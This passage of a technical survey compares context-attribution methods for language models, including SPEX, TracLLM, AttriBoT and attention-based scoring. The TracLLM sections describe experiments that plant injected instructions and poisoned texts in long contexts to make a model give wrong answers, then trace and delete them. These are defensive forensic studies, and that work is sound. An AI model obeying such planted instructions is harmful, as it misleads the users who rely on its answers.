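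3. **Decoding the set.** SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a fixed group of sources flipped, so that those present become absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped group contains an odd number of the sources in its set. Flipping each source separately would identify the set, but would take one repetition per source. SPEX instead takes its groups from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. It treats the pattern of signs as a received message and decodes it to find the set.
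4. **Passing messages between bins.** SPEX does all this with three independent wirings. When it decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bin in each wiring. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, ready for decoding. The process repeats until it finds nothing new.

The code tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when smaller coefficients in the same bin interfere. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of sources in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. They use t = 5, so decoding is guaranteed for a pair of sources with up to three wrong signs, but for a set of five only if every sign is correct.

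For 64 sources, the code supplies 35 groups to flip. Counting the unflipped version, SPEX runs each set of 256 contexts 36 times for each of the three wirings:

3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 runs of the model

Flipping sources one at a time would take 3 × 256 × 65 = 49,920 runs. The code saves far more runs in longer contexts. With 1,000 sources, SPEX needs 43,008 runs, while flipping them one at a time would take 768,768.

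The assumption of few large coefficients suits small groups of documents better than large ones. An existence game with five responsible sources has 32 coefficients spread over the 256 bins. With ten sources, it has 1,024 coefficients, or about four per bin, and all but one of the 1,024 are equally small. SPEX would then be unlikely to find bins with a single dominant coefficient, even though the dependence is easy to describe in words.

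### How ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs

Using tens of thousands of runs to explain one answer is impractical for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten by using a second regularity: when a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

To measure this, they took the sets with the k largest coefficients, dropped one member at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller set was also among those k. The rate averaged above 80% on 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning. The unanimity and existence games fit the pattern perfectly, since every non-empty subset of T* has a coefficient of the same size.

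ProxySPEX runs the model on random contexts and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree might split first on whether T₁ is present and then, only if it is, on whether T₂ is present, so it can represent an interaction without a list of all possible pairs. The algorithm then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the quality of the fit in tests on sentiment and captioning.

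The number of runs is α × n × log₂ n, and the experiments used α between 2 and 8. For 64 sources, that is between 768 and 3,072 runs. Running time fell about threefold for sentiment and fivefold for captioning, a smaller reduction than in the number of runs.

Decision trees are built one split at a time, so they can miss a combination of inputs that have no visible effect separately or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues confirmed this by testing boosted trees on artificial functions in which sets of five inputs had an effect but their subsets had none. The trees did poorly.

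In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a faster way to calculate interactions from the trees. It can also use the original runs to estimate a correction for what the trees missed. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of several kinds. The correction becomes noisier as sets grow, and they advise using it mainly with fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, the number of runs should far exceed nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest set scored. For 64 sources, this means far more than 64 runs for pairs and 4,096 for triples.

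### Results on questions and reviews

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as the sources, and from DROP, with single words as the sources. For both, v was the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. In the third task, DistilBERT classified film reviews by sentiment, again with words as the sources. The researchers removed text by replacing it with a placeholder instead of deleting it.

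The main measure, faithfulness, is the share of variance in v that a surrogate explains on 10,000 new random contexts. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear fits and with the best feasible Faith-Banzhaf fit. Faith-Banzhaf fits a term for every set up to a given size and weights all contexts equally.

| Task | Number of sources | SPEX | Linear fit | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
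| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (sets of up to 4) |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (up to 3) |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (up to 2) |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | Not feasible |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (up to 2) |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | Not feasible |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | Not feasible |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | Not feasible |

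Interactions clearly matter in these tasks, since the linear fit is worse in every row. But on HotpotQA contexts of 16 to 63 sentences, listing all the small sets described the interactions slightly better than SPEX did. SPEX is most useful where such a list would be too long, and even there it leaves 13% to 45% of the variance unexplained in the rows above.

A second test removes the few sources whose removal a surrogate predicts will change the output most. On contexts of 32 to 63 sources, SPEX beat all the other methods on HotpotQA and DROP and did about as well as pairwise methods on sentiment. This test suits surrogates with interactions, because they can predict that deleting both copies of a fact will change the output a lot even when deleting just one changes it little.

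Butler and colleagues used longer inputs, with 64 to 128 sentences for HotpotQA and 256 to 512 words for DROP and sentiment. ProxySPEX explained the output better than LASSO, and its advantage grew with the number of runs. The sources it picked for removal also had over 20% more influence. With this smaller number of runs, SPEX itself beat LASSO in the removal test only on sentiment.

HotpotQA also includes human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and measured the share of sentences in them that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of runs. In one context of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

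In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) question how much such agreement shows, although Yu also co-wrote *SPEX*. The annotations are a flat list that doesn't show how the pieces combine. The measure also ignores the sign of an interaction, so two marked sentences that repeat each other count as much as two that the model needs together. It tests whether SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not whether it distinguishes joint need from redundancy.

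An image example gives some evidence that the sign of an interaction can separate joint need from redundancy. A vision-language model described a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball." SPEX found positive interactions between the parts of the image showing the dog and those showing the ball, and negative interactions among different parts of the dog. We would expect these signs if the description needs both objects but does not need every part of the dog.

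The sign of a dividend is harder to interpret for sets of three. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the training images behind a classifier's predictions. Among images of the correct class, they called a set synergistic if its dividend was strongly positive and redundant if it was strongly negative. For pairs, this rule matches the two games. But three interchangeable images have a dividend of +1 as a triple, so the rule would wrongly call them synergistic. Butler and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and report a case where similar bird images were labeled synergistic because of larger interactions.

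### The effect of the scale

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it can change with the scale used for v. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.001 with neither passage, 0.01 with either one alone, and 0.1 with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.1 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.081, more than four times the sum of the passages' separate effects. On the log-probability scale, it is zero, because each passage multiplies the probability by ten whether or not the other is present.

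The sign can also change. The second and third rows below use the earlier example in which each passage adds 5 to the logit.

| Probability with neither, one and both | Interaction in probability | In log-probability | In logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.0003, 0.047, 0.88 | 0.79 | −2.03 | 0 |
| 0.12, 0.953, 0.9997 | −0.79 | −2.03 | 0 |

In the second row, the answer is unlikely unless both passages are present, which most people would call joint need. The interaction indicates joint need on the probability scale, is zero on the logit scale, and suggests redundancy on the log-probability scale. The interaction axioms do not determine which scale is right. The linearity axiom of Tsai and colleagues covers multiplying v by a constant or adding two games, but not taking a logarithm.

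Some results hold on every scale that keeps the values in the same order. If a passage has no effect alone but raises v when the other is present, the interaction is always positive. If it raises v alone but has no effect when the other is present, the interaction is always negative. The choice of scale therefore matters only when a passage has some effect in both situations, which is not the case in the idealised height and release-date examples.

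Anyone who claims that a model needed two documents together should therefore state the scale and all four values of v. Even a large interaction in probability may not mean that the model gives the answer only when both documents are present. In the first row, the answer has a probability of only 0.1 with both documents, so a model that always picks its most likely token might never give it.

The choice of scale is easy to overlook in published results. The main text of *ProxySPEX* gives perplexity as the value function for HotpotQA, but its appendix gives log-perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so the first row becomes 1,000, 100 and 10. Negating these values so that higher is better gives an interaction of −10 + 100 + 100 − 1,000 = −810. The same four measurements therefore indicate joint need on the probability scale, no interaction on the log-perplexity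 scale, and redundancy on the perplexity scale.

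## Can the responsible documents be found in a long context, with a guarantee?

Measuring interactions between passages takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. Finding only which passages belong to T* takes fewer, because one run can rule out many passages together. TracLLM, developed by Wang and colleagues, scores large groups of passages, discards the groups with the lowest scores, and divides the others until only single passages remain. Under certain assumptions, the search provably never discards a member of T* in a unanimity game or an existence game.

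### The search and its cost

The user first chooses K, the number of sources to report.

1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, and continue until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source. Any of the usual scores will do, but the proof uses the Shapley value.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the others from the context.
4. Split every remaining group that has more than one source, and go back to step 2. Stop when each of the K surviving groups is a single source.

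For a context of 200 passages and K = 5, the search has up to six rounds.

| Round | Groups to score | Passages per group | Passages in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 12–13 | 125 |
| 3 | 10 | 6–7 | 60–65 |
| 4 | 10 | 3–4 | 30–35 |
| 5 | 10 | 1–2 | 15–20 |
| 6 | Up to 10 | 1 | Up to 10 |

TracLLM estimates Shapley values by adding the groups one at a time in a random order and running the model after each addition. A round with 2K groups and e random orders takes about 2Ke runs. The number of rounds grows with log n, so the total is proportional to Ke log n. Sampling orders of all n sources directly takes en runs. With 20 orders, the search in the table takes at most 1,160 runs and direct sampling takes 4,000.

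The amount of text the model has to process falls further, because the context shrinks after every round. In the same example, the model processes about 45,000 passages in total during the search and 402,000 during plain sampling. If each source has L tokens, Wang and colleagues put the total at the order of KeLn tokens for TracLLM and eLn² for plain sampling. TracLLM's advantage therefore grows in proportion to n/K.

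### Why every member of T* survives

Under Proposition 1 of the paper, the K sources that the search reports include all of T* if the output is a unanimity or existence game and K is at least m. The proposition assumes exact Shapley values and an exact-match v.

The proof shows that if all of T* is in the context at the start of a round, it is still there at the end. A group without a member of T* never changes v, whatever else is in the context, so its Shapley value is 0. A group with a member has a positive Shapley value if it raises v in at least one order, because no contribution in either game is negative. In an existence game, the group raises v from 0 to 1 when it comes first. In a unanimity game, it does so when it comes last, because the output needs all of T*.

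Every group with a member therefore scores above 0, and every other group scores exactly 0. At most m groups can have a member, so all of them fit into the K places. The same argument applies in each later round, until only single sources are left. If K is larger than m, some irrelevant sources fill the remaining places, but they score 0, so the user can discard them.

In each round, the groups form a game of the same type. If g groups contain members of T*, each of these groups has a Shapley value of 1/g, however many members it contains. For example, if four of five members are in one group and the fifth is in another, both groups have a value of 1/2, so the group with one member is no more likely to be discarded than the other.

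Another way to score a group is to add up its members' Shapley values, which here gives 4/5 and 1/5. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proves that this sum is the only group score that satisfies its five axioms. But the sum requires calculating a value for every source, which TracLLM avoids.

### From the theorem to the working system

Unlike the system in the proposition, the one that Wang and colleagues tested samples orders, uses probabilities, averages only the largest contributions, and combines several scores.

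Estimates from a few random orders can miss a group that contains a member of T*, just as they can miss a single source. If there are five such groups, the probability that a given one gets no credit is 0.33 with 5 orders and 0.01 with 20. That group then scores 0, the same as the irrelevant groups, and one of them may take its place.

With 20 orders, the small chance that a group gets no credit adds up, because all five groups need credit in every round. The probability that all five get it is 94% in one round and about 70% over six rounds. With 5 orders, it is 4% in a single round. The *TracLLM-Kit* package, which the researchers released on PyPI, uses 5 orders in its example settings.

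Exact values are practical to compute if K is small. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, so the whole search in the table would take at most 5,376 runs, almost five times as many as with 20 orders. A user can therefore satisfy the first assumption of the proposition with enough runs.

The second difference is harder to remove. When v is a probability, an irrelevant group usually changes it a little, so the group's score is no longer exactly 0. The search still works if every score is less than 1/(2m) away from its ideal value, because groups with members then still score higher than the others. For m = 5 this limit is 0.1, and sampling 20 orders already gives a member's score a typical error of 0.09, which leaves little room for other errors.

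In the height example, a passage contributes only when it comes second, so averaging over both orders halves its score. To strengthen the signal, Wang and colleagues average only the top 20% of a group's contributions, which they call denoising. With 20 orders and five responsible groups, this raises a responsible group's average score from 0.2 to about 0.83 in the idealised games. For TracLLM with Shapley scores, denoising raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90 in one experiment, but the improvement in another was slight.

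Denoising does not affect the guarantee in the two games, where no contribution is negative. But it hides sources that suppress the output. In the delayed-release example, the report of a delay has a Shapley value of −1/6, and averaging only its top contributions changes this to 0. Random noise also raises the scores of irrelevant groups, since the method keeps the largest values. Wang and colleagues chose to keep the top 20% rather than the top 5% because the results were more stable.

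The full system runs the search three times, once each with single-text, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, which tend to be smaller, then gives each source the highest score it received in any search.

In the idealised games, single-text and leave-one-out scores together identify all of T*, so taking the maximum of the two gives the same guarantee as the proposition without sampling any orders. For 200 passages and K = 5, the two searches need about 120 runs. Shapley scores are needed only for other forms of dependence, such as (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄).

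### Where the guarantee fails

The proof does not extend to mixed dependence, even with exact Shapley values. Suppose the output needs T₂ and at least one of T₁ and T₃. The context has eight sources, K is 3, and the first four groups are {T₁, T₄}, {T₂, T₃}, {T₅, T₆} and {T₇, T₈}.

As a single source, T₁ has a Shapley value of 1/6, but its group, {T₁, T₄}, scores 0 because adding it never changes whether the output is produced. The group {T₂, T₃} yields the output alone, and no combination of the other groups does. {T₁, T₄} therefore ties with the two irrelevant pairs for the two remaining places. If the search breaks ties at random, it discards T₁ with probability 1/3, even though K equals the number of sources that matter.

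The search then reports T₂, T₃ and an irrelevant source. An investigator would conclude that the model needed both T₂ and T₃, even though T₁ could have replaced T₃. This error depends on how the sources are arranged. If T₂ shares its first group with an irrelevant source, the search keeps all three relevant sources. When the eight sources are arranged at random, the search loses one of the three about 10% of the time.

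The dual form, T₂ or (T₁ and T₃), can fail in a worse way. With the same groups, {T₁, T₄} again scores 0 and the search may discard it. T₃ has no effect without T₁, so it scores 0 in the next round and the search may discard it too. The report then contains T₂ and two irrelevant sources, and deleting all three doesn't change the output because T₁ and T₃ are still in the context.

A weaker guarantee holds for every monotone dependence. If the Shapley values are exact and K is at least the number of sources that make any difference, the search finds a sufficient set, one that yields the output by itself. This is because a group with a score of 0 never changes v and can be discarded safely. At most K groups have positive scores, so the search keeps them all. But the two examples show that the search can miss relevant sources and that deleting the sources it reports may not stop the output.

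Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to plant effective text that escapes the search. The proposition supports this only for attacks that follow one of the two games with at most K texts.

### Other searches with guarantees

Split-and-prune searches with Shapley values existed before TracLLM. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) introduced h-Shap, which divides an image into quadrants, computes their exact Shapley values from 16 runs of the classifier, and continues inside every quadrant that scores above a threshold. They prove that h-Shap finds the exact Shapley values in existence games, where any one relevant region is enough for the classifier's answer. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if at least one cell is infected.

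The guarantee no longer holds when the regions are too small. A region that contains only half a cell may not be recognisable, so the classifier needs several regions together. Teneggi and colleagues show this with patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

h-Shap would also have trouble with the height example, because it examines each region with the rest of the image masked. If the two passages were in different halves of a context, both halves would get positive scores at first. The search would then look inside one half with the other missing, find no effect, and stop. TracLLM avoids this by keeping all the surviving groups in the context together.

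For the two games alone, some methods with a guarantee need fewer runs of the model. Group testing finds infected people by testing mixed samples, where a test is positive if the sample includes at least one infected person. An existence game has the same structure, where the test is to run the model on some of the sources. In a unanimity game, the test is to delete some sources and see whether the output disappears. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) states that binary splitting, which repeatedly halves the set under test, finds all d infected members of a population of n in at most d⌈log₂ n⌉ + d + 1 tests.

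For five responsible passages among 200, that is 46 runs. The user does not have to choose K in advance. If the type of game is unknown, the user can try both kinds of test and check each result in m + 1 runs. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) describes a variant that reduces the number of tests to d log₂(n/d) plus a term proportional to d. These methods rely on clear yes-or-no results, so a single wrong answer can misdirect the search.

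Programmers use a related technique, delta debugging, to shrink an input that makes a program fail. It looks for a 1-minimal set, which still causes the failure but stops doing so if any single element is removed. If dependence is monotone, a 1-minimal set is the same as a minimal sufficient set. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists another assumption of the technique, that two separate subsets do not each cause the failure. An existence game with several sources violates this assumption, and a 1-minimal set then contains only one of the sources.

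Finding every minimal sufficient set in a mixed dependence is a known problem in learning theory. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014) studies it as learning an unknown "or" of "and" terms by testing inputs. This is equivalent to finding the edges of a hidden hypergraph whose points are the sources and whose edges are the minimal sufficient sets.

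According to *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022), finding s sets of up to r sources generally takes at least on the order of (2s/r)^(r/2) tests. For 50 sets of up to ten sources, this expression equals 100,000. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs on the order of n log⁵ n tests when no source belongs to more than one set. That case includes both games and (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄), but not T₂ and (T₁ or T₃), because T₂ is in both sets.

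The example with T₂ does fit a simpler problem, in which a test is positive if it includes at least one item from each of several separate groups. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) studies this problem and notes that treating it as a general hypergraph would require considerably more tests. Knowing the form of the dependence can therefore save an investigator many runs, but the investigator usually has to discover that form too.

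A guarantee can also be about the scores instead of T*. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, assuming the model's behavior is stable in a certain sense. For an existence game with several responsible sources, even exact scores would not identify T*.

### Five texts that each suffice

Wang and colleagues' main experiments test how attribution methods handle redundancy. They took 100 long documents from each of three datasets and inserted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at random positions in each document. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the model's output. The documents averaged about 11,000 words in MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, and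 18,000 in NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

A second set of experiments used the poisoned databases, with five false texts for each question. The last two columns below give the results for Natural Questions, one of the three datasets in these experiments. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted-text passages that the method reported. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

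| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | MuSiQue, seconds | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Single-text | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

The methods rank mostly as expected for an existence game. Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one copy leaves four others, and single-text scores do well because each copy is enough by itself. On MuSiQue, single-text scores match TracLLM's accuracy in about a hundredth of the time, so this experiment gives little reason to use TracLLM's search.

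A recall of 0.77 is close to the limit for a method that reports only five passages, which can't get much above 0.82. The precision and recall figures imply that each document has about six passages with planted text, counting an instruction that crosses a passage boundary as two.

The Shapley sampling results agree closely with the calculation about missing credit. In an existence game with m = 5, a member gets credit in at least one of 5 random orders with probability 0.67. With 5 orders, the measured precision on the three datasets with planted instructions was 0.68, 0.71 and 0.79. With 20 orders, the predicted probability is 0.99, and the measured precision was 0.95, 0.93 and 0.98. Some of this agreement may be luck, since v was a probability and some instructions crossed boundaries.

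With 20 orders, plain sampling was about as accurate as TracLLM but took much longer: 1,876 seconds against 404 on MuSiQue, and 4,280 against 645 on NarrativeQA. For a test context of 40,000 words, plain sampling took 18 times as long. The search therefore mainly saves time. Even so, TracLLM can take more than ten minutes for one answer, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for uses where speed is not the main concern, such as investigating an attack afterwards. *AttnTrace* (2025) also aims to reduce computation, but uses attention weights instead.

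ContextCite's lower precision is harder to explain. About 16 of its 500 ablations would delete all five copies, which should be enough to identify them in an idealised existence game. The real outputs probably depended on the context in a less orderly way than that game assumes.

The planted texts were also fairly easy to recognise without deleting any text. Picking the passages most similar in meaning to the output gave a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite, and asking GPT-4o to name the responsible passages gave 0.74. On one dataset with false texts, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.88, against 0.80 for TracLLM, but this fell to 0.55 when the planted texts included an instruction about citation.

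TracLLM had a clearer advantage over single-text scores when there were fewer planted texts. With one planted instruction, its recall was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for single-text scores, even though a single instruction should be the easiest case for both. One likely reason is that an instruction split between two passages works only when both are present, which makes it a unanimity game with m = 2.

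### Texts that work only together

Wang and colleagues tested joint need directly by planting two texts, one with false information and one with an instruction to use it. GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer in 65% of cases on MuSiQue and 75% on Natural Questions. They used the BLEU score as v because the model's probabilities were not available.

| Dataset and measure | Single-text | TracLLM |
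|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, recall | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| MuSiQue, precision | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Natural Questions, recall | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Natural Questions, precision | 0.15 | 0.36 |

TracLLM's precision is low only because it reports five passages when about two are responsible, so its precision can't exceed about 0.4. Its recall shows that it usually found both texts. Single-text scores usually missed them, as the theory predicts.

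The comparison omits leave-one-out, the obvious competitor. In a unanimity game, leave-one-out would find both texts with one deletion per passage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the search or the Shapley scores improve on simple deletion when the texts work only together. The experiment does show that the combined system can handle joint need and redundancy without the user knowing in advance which is present.

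A smaller experiment tested both patterns with harmless text. In one version, the researchers inserted the same invented fact three times into a 10,000-word context. In the other, they inserted three different facts and asked a question whose answer had to include all three. The first version resembles an existence game and the second a unanimity game, both with m = 3. TracLLM's recall was 0.96 in each. Deleting the five passages it reported reduced the share of correct answers to zero in both versions, from 76% in the first and 73% in the second.

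### Checking by deletion, and more texts than K

Deleting the passages the search reports is a useful test because it doesn't require deciding beforehand which passages should count. With three planted instructions and K = 5, the attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 77% to 3% after the deletion. On the datasets with false texts, some wrong answers remained, but most had another cause. On HotpotQA, for example, the rate fell from 68% to 19%, and the model gave the same wrong answers 17% of the time with no attack.

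The same test can show that K was too small. If the output does not change after the deletion, Wang and colleagues search the remaining context again, and repeat until the output changes. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average. Precision was 0.93 and recall 0.80, and the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

An existence game with m = 10 should take two searches. More than K groups contain members of T*, but these groups all have equal scores, so each of the K groups that survive contains at least one member. The first search ends with five members of T*, and the second finds the other five.

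Repeating the search does not help in the same way when the output needs more than K sources. Once the search discards a required group, the remaining context cannot produce the output, so every later score is 0 and gives the search no guidance. If the final report includes even one required source, deleting it changes the output and the procedure stops, even though other members of T* are still missing from the report. One extra run using only the reported sources can reveal the problem. If that run does not yield the output, the report is missing at least one required source.

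Repeating the search also works for one of the two mixed examples, T₂ or (T₁ and T₃). If the first report misses both T₁ and T₃, the model still produces the output after the reported documents are deleted, and a second search then finds T₁ and T₃. In the other example, T₂ and (T₁ or T₃), the model no longer produces the output once T₂ is deleted, so there is no second search and T₁ may remain undetected.

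### Results without planted text

Trinh and colleagues tested TracLLM on ordinary questions, using a version with leave-one-out-style scores. On cybersecurity questions with six context segments each, they compared methods by a measure that combines the sufficiency and necessity of the top segments. TracLLM ranked first in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of top segments.

On Qwen3-32B, the top three segments alone preserved the entire gain in accuracy, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other segments could evidently supply much of the same information. The weaker guarantee allows this pattern, in which the reported sources are sufficient but deleting them does not destroy the output. However, the search had little to discard with only six segments, so the test is better evidence about the scores than about searching a long context.

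Results were mixed on measures based on the output's probability. For Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, removing TracLLM's top five sources lowered the output's log-probability less than half as much as removing ContextCite's top five. For Qwen3-8B on the same questions, removing TracLLM's top five lowered it more.

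## Can dependence be estimated without many deletions?

Deletion methods run the model once for every source or every ablation, and each run processes much of the context again. Doubling a document's length doubles both the number of leave-one-out runs and the length of each run, so the total computation roughly quadruples. *AttnTrace* reports that on stories averaging 18,409 words, exact leave-one-out took 464 seconds per answer and ContextCite took 648. Both are too slow for a search assistant that shows its sources with every answer.

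Several methods estimate the effects of deletions with less computation. Their usefulness depends on which score they estimate as well as how accurately they estimate it. If two documents each suffice for an answer, exact leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, and so would a method that predicted leave-one-out scores perfectly.

### Faster leave-one-out

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate leave-one-out scores on the log-probability scale. They combine three techniques.

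- **Reusing computation.** A language model's intermediate results for a token depend only on the tokens before it. If we delete the 60th of 100 sentences, the results for the first 59 stay the same, so the program can store them once and reuse them. In theory this halves the arithmetic, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
- **Scoring groups first.** The program deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then deletes single sentences from this shortened context. With 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, of which it keeps two, the model processes 10 × 90 + 20 × 19 = 1,280 sentences instead of 100 × 99 = 9,900.
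- **Using a smaller model.** A small "proxy" model from the same family calculates how probable the large model's output is after each deletion. The proxy can supply the final scores, or it can just discard unpromising sources before the large model scores the rest.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-70B as the large model and three question-answering datasets. Liu and colleagues identified sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores and measured how near the top each faster method ranked them. On HotpotQA, the large model's scores correlated at 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter proxy and at 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter proxy. The combined techniques could be more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and still match it better than earlier methods did. ContextCite was one of these earlier methods, but it estimates a different score, so its disagreement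 with leave-one-out is not necessarily an error.

Scoring groups first works best when the sentences in a paragraph don't interact. If a paragraph states the *Andor* date twice, deleting the paragraph destroys the answer, but each sentence has a leave-one-out score of zero. If the two statements are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero and the program may discard either or both. If it discards only one, the other is the only copy left and scores 1, so the approximation would find a source that the exact method misses. Such cases were probably uncommon on HotpotQA, where Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores.

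A proxy can also go wrong if it learned different facts in training from the large model. A document may be essential to a small model but redundant for a large one that already learned the same fact. Trinh and colleagues show how much this knowledge can matter by comparing AttriBoT's rankings for Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on material that included half of the context segments. The rankings' agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33. The other three methods they tested did little better, at 0.36 to 0.43.

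### Gradients and their corrections

Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output's log-probability is to small changes in a source. Computing them takes only one backward pass through the model, which uses more compute than an ordinary run but covers every token at once.

The gradient describes small changes near the full context, so it has the same difficulty with duplicates as leave-one-out. Let w₁ and w₂ be how far two passages are faded out, from 0 for present to 1 for deleted. A simple smooth version of the unanimity game is v = (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂), and a simple smooth version of the existence game is v = 1 − w₁w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, fading the first passage lowers v at a rate of 1 in the unanimity game and 0 in the existence game, which are the same as the leave-one-out scores.

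Real gradients are also noisy. In the *AttnTrace* tests with five planted texts, a gradient method's precision was only 0.05 to 0.33. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that a different choice of gradient helps. Its Fisher Scope looks for tokens that change the model's whole distribution over next tokens, not just the probability of the token it chose. It uses one backward pass, and in most settings it matched or beat methods aimed at the chosen token, measured by how far that token's log-probability fell after deletions.

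*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* uses gradients to estimate exact leave-one-out values. It fades a source by reducing the attention that other tokens can give it. The gradient gives the initial slope of the log-probability as the source fades, but the slope predicts the effect of full deletion only if the log-probability falls in a straight line. The method therefore also estimates how the line bends:

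1. Choose a random amount of fading for every source, and calculate how the whole gradient would change in that direction.
2. For each source, multiply the change in its gradient by its own random amount. (The random amounts are complex numbers, so the method multiplies by the complex conjugate.)
3. Repeat with new random amounts and average. The effects of the other sources tend to cancel, leaving the source's own curvature.
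4. Estimate higher-order bends in the same way, and delete for real the few sources whose estimates are too noisy.

The number of model evaluations needed for an error proportional to ε is on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the number of sources. The paper also proves that no method using the same kind of gradient information can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms in the Taylor series shrink fast enough. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer, the terms shrank over the four orders measured. The researchers call this a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages it may be faster to delete each one.

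### Learning which attention to trust

When a language model processes a token, it combines information from earlier tokens, giving each an attention weight. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which produces its own set of weights. The model already computes these weights when it writes an answer, so using them for attribution takes very little extra computation.

The simplest approach averages a source's attention over all heads. In the earlier tests of ContextCite, this worked well for some models and badly for others. One reason is that heads attend to different things. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the context, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words.

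AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the 2025 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much to rely on each head. It gives source i the score

score(i) = Σ θ_h A_h(i), summed over all heads h

where A_h(i) is the attention from the output to source i in head h, and θ_h is the learned weight of that head. To train these weights, the researchers took 2,000 examples, deleted a random half of the tokens 32 times in each, and chose the θ_h so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens best predicted the logit of the output. They did this once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one model run.

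AT2 beat average attention and gradients, and worked nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces outputs to images and audio as well as text, also found that trained attention weights recovered evidence that weighting late layers equally missed. Both kinds of attention method need access to the model's internals, so neither can run directly on a model available only through a provider's interface.

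AT2 approximates the effects of randomly deleting about half the sources, so its target is close to the Banzhaf value. This target is positive for interchangeable sources, unlike AttriBoT's, but it does not distinguish them from sources that must all be present to produce the answer.

### When attention spreads over similar texts

Interchangeable sources cause a different problem for attention. In each head, the weight of token j is

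α_j = exp(β_j) / Σ exp(β_i)

where β_j measures how well token j matches what the head is looking for, and the sum covers all tokens in view. The weights add up to 1, so similar tokens have to share. If m tokens match equally well, none can get more than 1/m. *AttnTrace* proves a more general upper bound, which equals 1/m when the tokens' internal representations are identical. When the researchers planted more texts that all led to the same answer, the highest attention weight on any planted token did fall.

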